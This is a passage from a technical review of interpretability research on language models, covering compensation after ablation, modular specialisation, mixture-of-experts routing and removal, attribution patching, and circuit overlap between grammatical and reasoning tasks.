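Setting the same neuron to zero gives a dose of +5. If the formula held at that dose, zero ablation would make the signal for Austria five times stronger instead of removing it. When the question is about Australia, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5. Mean ablation does better because the mean usually lies near the midpoint, but it can still give an extreme dose when a pair of inputs has nearly equal activations.

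Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different doses. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later part, defined as the amount by which the verdict's margin fell when they gave that part the value it had on the partner statement. A positive E means that the part supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

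**E = own + γλ**

Here "own" is the part's contribution to the verdict when the core favours neither answer, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A part with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because its contribution falls as the signal gets stronger. A part with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes some of the signal on.

One late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own contribution of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.2. It opposes the verdict in all three conditions, lowering the margin by 3.0 at full signal, by 1.8 at the midpoint and by 0.6 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the first two conditions would see the neuron make up for 1.2 points of the loss and might mistake it for a backup.

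Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts (neurons and other single directions in which a layer can write), and 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. These proportions probably don't hold for networks in general, because the parts were chosen for their effect on words such as "true" and "false". A part counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if its response was not a straight line.

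They checked the shape separately by fitting each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line did better, so the response is smooth and nearly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, outside the natural range, the response levels off and the law fails. Apart from one check on GPT-2 small, all the evidence comes from a single kind of task with a one-word answer.

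The weights provide some support for the idea that the response exists before any ablation. The more closely a part's input weights align with what the core writes into the stream, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

### The two accounts on the same circuit

The check on GPT-2 small used the name-mover circuit, so the two accounts can be compared directly:

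| | Gong and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads they disturb | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| How | Set to zero | Moved in steps towards their values for the same sentence with the names exchanged |
| What they measure in other heads | Growth in the size of the ablation effect | Slope of the contribution against the dose |
| What they find | The known backups rank high | Seven of ten later heads follow the law, all as counterweights |
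| Explanation | Dormant heads become important | A response that is always present shows up |

Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup head, 11.2, at −0.13. Head 10.0, which Gong and colleagues remove as a name mover, also offsets the other two name movers.

The two methods tend to pick out different heads. Conditional co-ablation gives a negative score to a head that opposes the answer strongly in the intact model and weakly after the ablation, because the head's effect has shrunk. A dose experiment assigns a slope to any head that responds, including this one. Conditional co-ablation could therefore find every backup in a model and still miss the head that compensates most.

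Gong and colleagues' own measurements suggest that it would miss a good deal here. They added up the direct effects on the margin of three groups of heads:

| | Intact model | Name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained about 1.1 and the other 133 heads about 1.2, so roughly half of the compensation came from outside the backups. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, and weaker suppression by these two is the most likely source of much of the 1.2 gain. The dose account fits this half of the compensation better.

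This explanation fits the backups less well. They add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they are already active and support the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call a head a counterweight if its slope is negative, but such a head may still support the answer. With E = 0.10 − 0.05λ, for example, a head contributes 0.05 at full signal and 0.10 at the midpoint. It contributes more when the name movers contribute less, even though it was not opposing the answer at full signal.

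Rescaling explains little of the compensation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, their AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation in the true-or-false task to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda's figure was roughly 30%, but Ahmad and colleagues mostly reversed a signal instead of removing a head's whole output.

### Telling a switch from a counterweight

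A backup that switches on should do nothing while the signal weakens a little, and then respond once the signal passes some threshold. A counterweight should respond from the start, in proportion. Gong and colleagues have data on this, because they also weakened the name movers in steps. The last column gives the further loss of margin from ablating one backup, averaged over the eight:

| Name movers weakened by | Margin | Further loss from ablating a backup |
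|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015, almost exactly the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues would predict, with no sign of a threshold. But these are averages over many sentences. If a backup switched on abruptly at a different point for each sentence, the average could still rise smoothly. Curves for individual sentences would show whether this happens.

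A straight line doesn't prove that a head was active beforehand. In Gong and colleagues' constructed example, the backup's effect is (1 − q)w. If q can take values between 0 and 1, that is a straight line with a negative slope, so the perfectly idle backup would count as a counterweight. Researchers can tell an idle head from an opposing one by the level of the line at full signal, which they can find by ablating the head in the intact model. The margin should rise if the head was opposing the answer, stay the same if it was idle, and fall if it was helping. It fell by 0.30 when Gong and colleagues ablated the eight backups together, and rose when Wang and colleagues disrupted the direct effect of 10.7 or 11.10.

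Holding a compensating head at its original output after removing the name movers is less useful for telling the two accounts apart. Doing this to the eight backups reduces the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that their change in behaviour matters. But both accounts predict a reduction, because a counterweight frozen at its original output keeps opposing at full strength.

Making the signal stronger than normal would better distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A counterweight should then push back harder, while a backup that responds only to a failure should stay idle. Ahmad and colleagues used doses no higher than +1, and Gong and colleagues only weakened the name movers. Rushing and Nanda ran a similar experiment in GPT-2 medium by adding a head's own output to the stream that the head reads. One head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added, as if the head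 contributed less when its output was already present.

Rushing and Nanda suggest on this basis that many heads can do the same job, and that each does whatever part of it earlier heads have left undone. The name-mover circuit fits this description quite well. On more varied text, the backups copy names even without any ablation. In the Mary and John sentences, they also start copying if they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers acted. Rushing and Nanda add that induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, so the idea may apply only to jobs that several layers can share.

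## Do boundaries in the architecture mark boundaries in function?

Engineers designed the phone's speech encoder, adapter and language model as separate parts with separate jobs, and named each part after its job. The heads that copy names in GPT-2 small were never meant to be separate in this way. Experiments are still needed to test whether each of the phone's parts does its job without help from the others, though the design makes this natural to assume.

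### Two small networks joined by a few connections

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on a task that divides cleanly between two modules. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether their sum was odd or even. If each module recognises its own digit, it only has to send the other module one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

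Inside a module, every neuron connected to every other. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections existed. The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that run inside modules, minus the share expected if someone rewired the same connections at random. With two equal modules the first share is 1/(1 + p) and the second is one half, so

**Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)**

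| Share of possible connections (p) | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 11% | 69 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways. They trained a probe to identify each digit from one module's activations. They trained a readout on both modules together, then ablated one module and checked which digit the readout got wrong. They also measured how similar a module's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied. Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1. For example, a probe on each module might identify that module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the accuracies are rescaled to make chance 0 and perfect accuracy 1. They become 0.94 and 0.56, and the specialisation score is their unrounded difference,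 0.39.

All three scores stayed low over most of the range and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Even when Q was above 0.4, which counts as very modular, specialisation was weak. This is surprising partly because of the scale, on which every network with 69 connections or fewer falls between 0.4 and 0.5. Béna and Goodman say that Q may not be the best measure.

Specialisation also depended on more than sparse connections. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be equal, since knowing one then helps to predict the other. When both modules received both pictures, specialisation depended mostly on module size, and appeared when a module had too few neurons to recognise two digits.

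However, if module 1 recognises a 7 and sends the answer to module 2, a probe will find the 7 in module 2 as well, and the specialisation score will fall even though module 1 did all the recognising. When Béna and Goodman measured specialisation step by step, it collapsed as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. This could mean that the modules had begun to share the work of recognition, or only that they were sending each other their answers.

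### Looking for the weights behind a subtask

An older method starts from a function and looks for its boundary in the network. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks with no designed modules, froze the weights, and searched for the weights that each subtask depends on. They looked for weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron without using any of the same weights.

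The search learns a mask, which is a list of the weights to keep. Each weight i gets an adjustable number lᵢ that sets its probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At every step the algorithm draws a random set of weights to keep, runs the subtask with the rest at zero, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

**subtask loss + α Σ lᵢ**

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight stays only if removing it would worsen performance on the subtask. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

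In one experiment a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The pairs had separate input and output units, but the operation was the same, so one adder could have served for both. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask for each sum, and also tested the network with the masked weights removed. These are the accuracies for a feedforward network, where guessing gives 1%:

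| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those found for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those found for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those found for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those found for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clean double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. The network had learned addition twice. A recurrent network also did so, even when it received the pairs one after the other. In a companion task, a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Assuming one module per function would give the wrong count for the double adder, which has two modules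 for the same function.

A mask is learned by optimisation, so it could in principle assemble a subnetwork that the intact network never uses. The inverted-mask results in the table address much of this concern, because removing the selected weights impairs the sum they were selected for and mostly spares the other.

Masks have since become a less favoured measure of modularity. In an earlier version of their paper, Béna and Goodman used them alongside retraining and correlation. The mask score began to rise when fewer than about 11% of the possible connections were present, while the other two scores began to rise only below about 1%. They also warned that the result depends on choices such as the learning rate. The 2025 version does not use masks. In it, they agree with Csordás and colleagues that networks with specialised parts do not always reuse those parts in new combinations.

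Networks don't always separate two tasks. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks had to remember two independent things. Their neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training also penalised the information shared by two groups of neurons.

### Removing experts from language models

Many current language models, such as Mixtral, have another kind of boundary, between the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the layer's experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight per layer for each token. Designers adopted this arrangement mainly because it saves computation, but the name "expert" suggests that one might specialize in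 medicine and another in law.

If experts divide the work, removing one should worsen predictions for the tokens it handles. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a time in the model OLMoE, starting with those the router weighted most. At the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, so the right next token kept about 92% of its probability. At the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431 nats, and the right token kept about 65%.

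Removing one expert moved the stream about 41 times as far at the last layer as at the first. The early experts may add very little, so the others did not necessarily take over when an early one was removed.

Engmann and colleagues also tested whether removing the experts a model uses most harms it most. At 200 positions in a text, they compared the loss after removing the most-used active expert with the loss after removing the least-used active one. They repeated this with three other statistics that engineers use to choose experts for deletion, at five layers in each of three models. None of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable difference. The intervals were wide enough to hide small effects, but how often the router picks an expert is clearly poor evidence of what that expert contributes.

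Other removals had larger effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave their model the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and disabled the expert with the highest weight in one layer. The probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This would be evidence of a medical expert only if disabling a different active expert left that probability unchanged.

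Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, made that kind of comparison in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified the experts most often selected for religious words, removed one of them while the model completed sentences about religion, and compared the result with removing another expert whose output was about as large. Removing the first expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the second, with a confidence interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. They call the result inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for a single missing expert.

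In some models, the router's first choice does seem to matter more than the other active experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity (2026)* compared the effect of replacing the top-ranked expert to that of replacing all the lower-ranked active experts together. Replacing the top expert had the larger effect at every layer reported for Mixtral and a DeepSeek model, by 0.009 to 0.114 nats. The same was true at layer 4 of OLMoE, but at layers 8 and 16 replacing the lower-ranked experts had the larger effect.

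### Subject, type of token, or neither

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons within the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the stream on texts about a subject, taking the router's weight into account. For each subject, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. The sets selected from two samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for different subjects.

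These sets are spread unevenly across experts. The experts in which a subject was over-represented made up 13 to 23% of all experts but held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for that subject alone. The router also sent them more tokens from that subject than from others. An expert can therefore partly specialise in chemistry or code while still processing other subjects.

Alternatively, the router may sort tokens by type, and subjects may differ only because they use different words. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every subject. The overlap between subjects rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so token type explains part of the pattern. But 74 to 91% of the gap between same-subject and different-subject overlap remained. Only 6 to 11 token types met this condition, so the sample is narrow, but the result does show that the same token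 can engage different neurons in different contexts.

Zhou and colleagues then set the top 10% of neurons for one subject to zero. Zeroing the top neurons for code lowered scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models, including one that had scored 98%. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score on any test by more than 15.9 points.

This contrast is striking but isn't a dissociation, because they tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. The results therefore don't show whether the model without its code neurons could still do mathematics. The subject sets also include neurons that matter for many subjects, whereas a random 10% contains mostly neurons that matter little for any. Scores on programming and mathematics tests drop easily, since one wrong token can spoil a long answer. When Zhou and colleagues removed a random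 25% of neurons from Qwen3, scores on two programming tests and one mathematics test fell below 1%, while scores on several multiple-choice tests fell much less. A better control would be to remove the code neurons and test mathematics, then remove the mathematics neurons and test programming.

Some evidence counts against the simplest objection, that removing any highly active 10% of neurons breaks the model. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons found with ordinary Chinese text lowered the score on a Chinese exam from 84% to 77%, while removing those found with Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. The format of a task may therefore matter as much as its subject.

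In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts are divided mainly by small, specific jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than by subject or type of token. A language model labelled each expert based on the texts where that expert's output was largest. For 30 of these experts, Herbst and colleagues created new sentences that should require the labelled job. On these sentences, the expert was usually among the eight in its layer that added most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router mostly didn't select it.

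This account would explain why the other two each seem partly right. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets will favour both mathematical texts and certain tokens. But the evidence consists of direct effects, and an expert can add to a word's score even when the model would produce the word without it. If the label is right, removing the expert should leave brackets unclosed in LaTeX but not in program code.

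Athmaram and colleagues got clearer results by forcing tokens onto experts than by removing experts. For colons in program code, they raised the router's score for one chosen expert in each of 32 layers, using the experts that process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they forced randomly chosen experts. They also built a route from Chinese religious words. In English sentences, this route made religious words seven times as likely as a random route did, but their probability was still below 1% and the model's text hardly changed.

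Forcing gave the chosen experts about 0.96 of the total weight, whereas a top expert normally gets about 0.42. When the experts were forced at the normal weight, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as usual, though a second list of religious words showed no reliable rise. So which expert runs matters, because the experts differ in what they can push the model towards. But this doesn't show that the model depends on any one of them when none is forced.

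### When training asks for a division

Experts can become much more specialised if the training rewards it. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models (2026)* plotted the mix of subjects that each expert handles. Most experts handled a fairly even mix after standard training, but most concentrated on one subject when training included an added objective that pushes different subjects towards different experts.

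*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* added new experts to existing models, trained them to hold hazardous biological knowledge, and then tested the effect of removing them. In one model, removing the new experts lowered the score by 15.1 points on a test of that knowledge and by 1.0 point on a test of general knowledge. In the one run with detailed figures, removing the same number of original experts at random changed each score by 0.7 points. Removals from ordinary models have not clearly produced such a selective loss. However, the model without the new experts still scored about 64% on the hazardous test, where guessing would give 25%, which means that much of the knowledge was elsewhere in the model.

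### Why a boundary might hold, and why it might not

One reason to expect specialisation is that a narrow connection limits how much information can pass between modules. In the digit task, suppose a module receives only one bit about the other digit, indicating whether it is odd or even. Five digits fit either answer, so if all digits are equally common, no probe could identify the other digit more than 20% of the time. Identifying it reliably would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Counting connections can underestimate how much information gets through, because one connection that carries a precise number over several time steps can convey far more than a bit.

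Separate training is another reason a boundary in the architecture may mark one in function. A module that finished training before another existed can't have learned to rely on it, and won't learn to later if engineers freeze its weights.

The opposing argument is that end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together, rewards only the final answer. Write the phone's computation as L(A(E(x))), where E is the encoder, A the adapter and L the language model. Now take any reversible operation R, add it to the end of the encoder, and undo it at the start of the adapter:

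**L(A(R⁻¹(R(E(x))))) = L(A(E(x)))**

Both arrangements give the same answer and therefore the same loss, so minimising the loss favours neither. R might only shuffle the numbers, or it might be a useful step towards recognising words. In the second case, part of the work has moved from the adapter to the encoder, but the phone still does the same thing.

Mixture-of-experts models fit this argument well. Their designers usually train all the experts together, and every expert reads from and writes to the same wide interface, a stream of 2,048 numbers per token in the models that Zhou and colleagues studied. The router separates the experts, and nothing in ordinary training requires it to sort tokens by subject.

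### What this predicts for an adapter

Both arguments lead to the same prediction if the encoder and the language model are frozen and only the adapter learns. The encoder's activations stay the same, so none of the adapter's work can move into it. The adapter has to turn the encoder's output into something the language model can use, so its function depends on both of them. It may only need to change the format if the encoder already separates words, but the same adapter would have to do some of the recognising if the encoder gives little more than a description of the sound.

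Even with its weights frozen, the language model may not work as it does on text, because the adapter may learn to produce vectors that no written sentence produces, and these could activate pathways that text does not.

If all three parts train together, there are arguments both for and against expecting their functions to stay separate. An adapter that passes on thousands of numbers per vector is a wide connection, so the results on small networks suggest that it won't keep their functions separate by itself. But joint training may change modules little if they start out well trained. A cascade has a much narrower connection, since the language model can't respond to a tone of voice that the transcript leaves out.

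An engineer could check whether work has moved by putting the original encoder back into the jointly trained phone. If the phone still answers well, the encoder's part of the work has hardly changed. If it fails, she still can't tell, because joint training may only have changed the format in which the encoder passes information to the adapter. She could then train a new adapter for the original encoder, keeping the language model fixed. If the phone answers well again, a change of format is the more likely explanation, provided that the new adapter is too small to learn the missing work itself.

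## Can functions be localised when representations are distributed?

Nothing in ordinary training forces a single neuron to carry a single piece of information. Take a layer in the phone with only two neurons, which has to pass on two facts about each question. Let a be 1 if the country is Austria and −1 if it is Australia, and let b be 1 if the speaker wants the capital and −1 if the speaker wants the currency. Suppose the layer writes a along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and b along the direction (1, −1)/√2, so that

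**neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2**

Later layers can recover a by adding the two activations and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and dividing by √2. If an experimenter sets neuron 1 to zero, the reading of a becomes (a − b)/2 and the reading of b becomes (b − a)/2, so both are corrupted. If she instead removes the direction (1, 1)/√2, by subtracting the part of the two activations that lies along it, the reading of a becomes 0 and the reading of b stays correct.

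| Question | True a, b | Readings with neuron 1 silenced | Readings with a's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Austria | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Currency of Austria | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Capital of Australia | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Currency of Australia | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

Silencing neuron 1 makes the phone lose both facts on two of the questions and neither fact on the other two. Nobody could guess from this pattern what the layer represents. Mean ablation would give the same pattern, because neuron 1 averages zero over the four questions. Removing the direction instead makes the phone lose the country, but it retains what the speaker wants to know about that country.

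So the country has a definite place in this layer, although both neurons help to carry it. Distribution over neurons doesn't rule out localisation to directions. (Concept erasure, which a later section applies to speech models, relies on this.)

The two directions in the example are at right angles, so the experimenter can remove one feature without affecting the other. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't keep all of their directions at right angles. If c is the cosine of the angle between two directions, removing one leaves 1 − c² of the other feature's signal. If three features have directions evenly spaced in the plane of two neurons' activations, c is −0.5 for each pair, so removing any one direction takes away a quarter of each other feature's signal. The experimenter also has to find the direction, usually from labelled examples, and later layers may never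 use the one she finds.

### Estimating a million patches at once

Mixing features does no harm in the stream between layers, where the model's parts only add numbers. It can do harm inside a feed-forward block, because each neuron there applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, such as turning negative values into zero, and this affects mixed features differently from features that each have their own neuron. Training may therefore tend to align features with single neurons, which gives researchers some reason to look for them there.

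In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han and colleagues looked for such neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. For example, the right verb is "stand" after "the actresses" but "stands" after "the actress". In another pair, Ali feels joyful if he has just won the competition and sad if he has just lost it.

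Activation patching could show how much each neuron contributes to the difference, but it needs a separate run for every neuron, and one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 1.8 million of them. Han and colleagues used an approximation called attribution patching, which scores all the neurons from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients:

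**score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient**

The gradient is the rate at which the right answer's lead over the alternative changes as the neuron's activation rises. Suppose a neuron in the phone has an activation of 4 for Austria and 6 for Australia, and the lead of "Vienna" over "Canberra" falls by 0.5 for each unit the activation rises. The score is (4 − 6) × (−0.5) = 1, so patching in the value for Australia should reduce the lead by about 1. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and later layers use that difference.

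The estimate is exact if the lead changes linearly between the two activations. If the change is nonlinear, the gradient at one end can give a poor estimate.

### Neurons for four kinds of task

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

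They then checked the estimates with real interventions. They took the neurons found for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to their activations on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
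|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The figures are losses of accuracy in points. They amount to double dissociations among language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. The differences for social reasoning were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

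The overlap is low even within a domain. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their members, so more than three-quarters of one task's top neurons are not among the top neurons for a typical task in the same domain. The 12.9% is an average that includes close variants, such as the same sums in digits and in words, which probably raise it. Tasks from different domains share about 6% of their neurons, whereas random sets of this size would share roughly 0.1%. The four domains are therefore only partly separate. Their neurons are also in the same middle and late layers, though language has many in the early layers too.

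The separation between domains depends on how many neurons are selected. With the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across them, but with the top 5% it is only 1.4 times. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B reduced performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The specialised neurons are far fewer than the neurons shared across domains.

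The choice of substitute matters even more. In Qwen2.5-32B, patching the formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but mean ablation lowered them by only 8.0 and zero ablation by 6.2. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7. This suggests that the headline figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects spoofing. The model keeps most of its performance when the neurons' information is removed. Mean ablation was selective, lowering scores in other domains by at most a point, but the losses it caused are too small to justify calling these neurons the place where the model reasons.

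The grouping might come from vocabulary alone, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, and found little grouping apart from language. This is weaker evidence against the vocabulary explanation than it seems, because GPT-2 tends to give the same answer to both prompts in a pair, which leaves hardly any change of answer to trace to particular neurons.

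A better control compared the neurons with the wording directly. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by the best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after Han and colleagues allowed for similar wording, though the effect was much smaller when they used the best measure (0.14) than with three cruder ones (0.38 to 0.47). None of these controls takes the answers into account. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a neuron that only makes numbers more likely as answers would count towards arithmetic. Testing the model on sums that it has to answer with "odd" or "even" would help to distinguish such neurons from those that contribute to the calculation.

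### Grammar and its uses

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got a less clear-cut result. They compared five "formal" tasks, which test grammar and word choice, with five "functional" tasks, which use language to recall a fact, compare years or keep track of objects. They looked for circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and built these circuits from connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than from single neurons.

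They scored every connection by a refined form of attribution patching, which takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and so copes better with curves. Then they added connections to the circuit, highest scores first, until it was faithful enough when everything outside it ran on activations from the alternative prompt:

**faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the alternative prompt) / (whole model's score − score on the alternative prompt)**

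They stopped at 85%. The circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average, depending on the task. Hanna and colleagues compared them in two ways. They calculated the overlap, as Han and colleagues did for neurons, and they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks to see how much of the performance it recovered. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
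|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Judging by how much circuits overlap, there is no language region. Circuits for two grammatical tasks overlap barely more than a circuit for grammar and one for comparing years. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlap by only 0.43, although the tasks are nearly the same.

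Running one task's circuit on another gives a clearer division, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these results, the formal ones formed their own cluster. They defend this measure by arguing that overlap counts every connection equally, whereas a circuit performs another task well only if it includes the connections that matter most to that task. The argument is fair, but the scores are low. A circuit that recovers 11% of another grammatical task's performance can't do that task, so the two share a few important steps at most.

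The functional tasks might overlap with the formal ones just because they are worded in English. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without language, sums in symbols and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, about as much as those for the other functional tasks did. Every circuit contained all of its model's feed-forward blocks. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

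The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Han and colleagues found a ratio of 1.4 for the top 5% of neurons, and Hanna and colleagues' ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is also about 1.4. A circuit that has to recover 85% of performance must include many moderately important parts, which are the parts that tasks share. Hanna and colleagues also chose tasks that were less alike and used smaller models.

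### A language region found with zeros

Hanna and colleagues object to how earlier researchers reached their reported finding of a language region in language models. Zhang and colleagues (2024) zeroed a set of weights and found that performance fell in many languages. They didn't check whether the damage was confined to language, so the weights may be essential to everything the model does.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then zeroed them. But a few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, so they are likely to show a large difference between almost any two sets of inputs. Just rounding the values of these neurons can ruin a model, so zeroing them would too, whether or not they have anything to do with language.

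The same problem affects newer work. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1% of the weights in six models, choosing those that mattered in English, Chinese and French alike. They used each model's activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%, and they conclude that these weights form a shared core for language.

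In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model seems to be choosing among. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than random guessing. Such a model would have lost almost any ability. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose comparing the lesion with others that do equal damage to the model's predictions. Their smaller lesions are more informative. When they zeroed weights that mattered mainly for one language, the model kept working, and its predictions worsened most for listeners who spoke that language.

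### Social reasoning and implied meaning

Functions that a researcher lists separately may also depend on the same parts. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, and pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68.

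To find units involved in theory of mind, the researchers compared activations on matched stories. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. In a control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date, and the model has to say what it shows. Both involve false information, but only the first involves a false belief. In each of 20 models, the researchers zeroed the units that most reliably distinguished the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units that distinguished the stories least.

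Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, as one would expect if the two share parts. The losses were 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics on the scale of the statistical model. But these were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than the losses from zeroing the control units, which suggests that most of the harm came from zeroing that many units of any kind.

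Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Contrary to one of their predictions, the lesions did not reliably hurt performance on pragmatics more than on general language tests. They also hurt the ability to keep track of objects, so the shared parts may support something more basic than reasoning about minds. These results don't contradict Han and colleagues, whose language tasks tested grammar and the meanings of single words but not what speakers imply.

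### What a random control has to match

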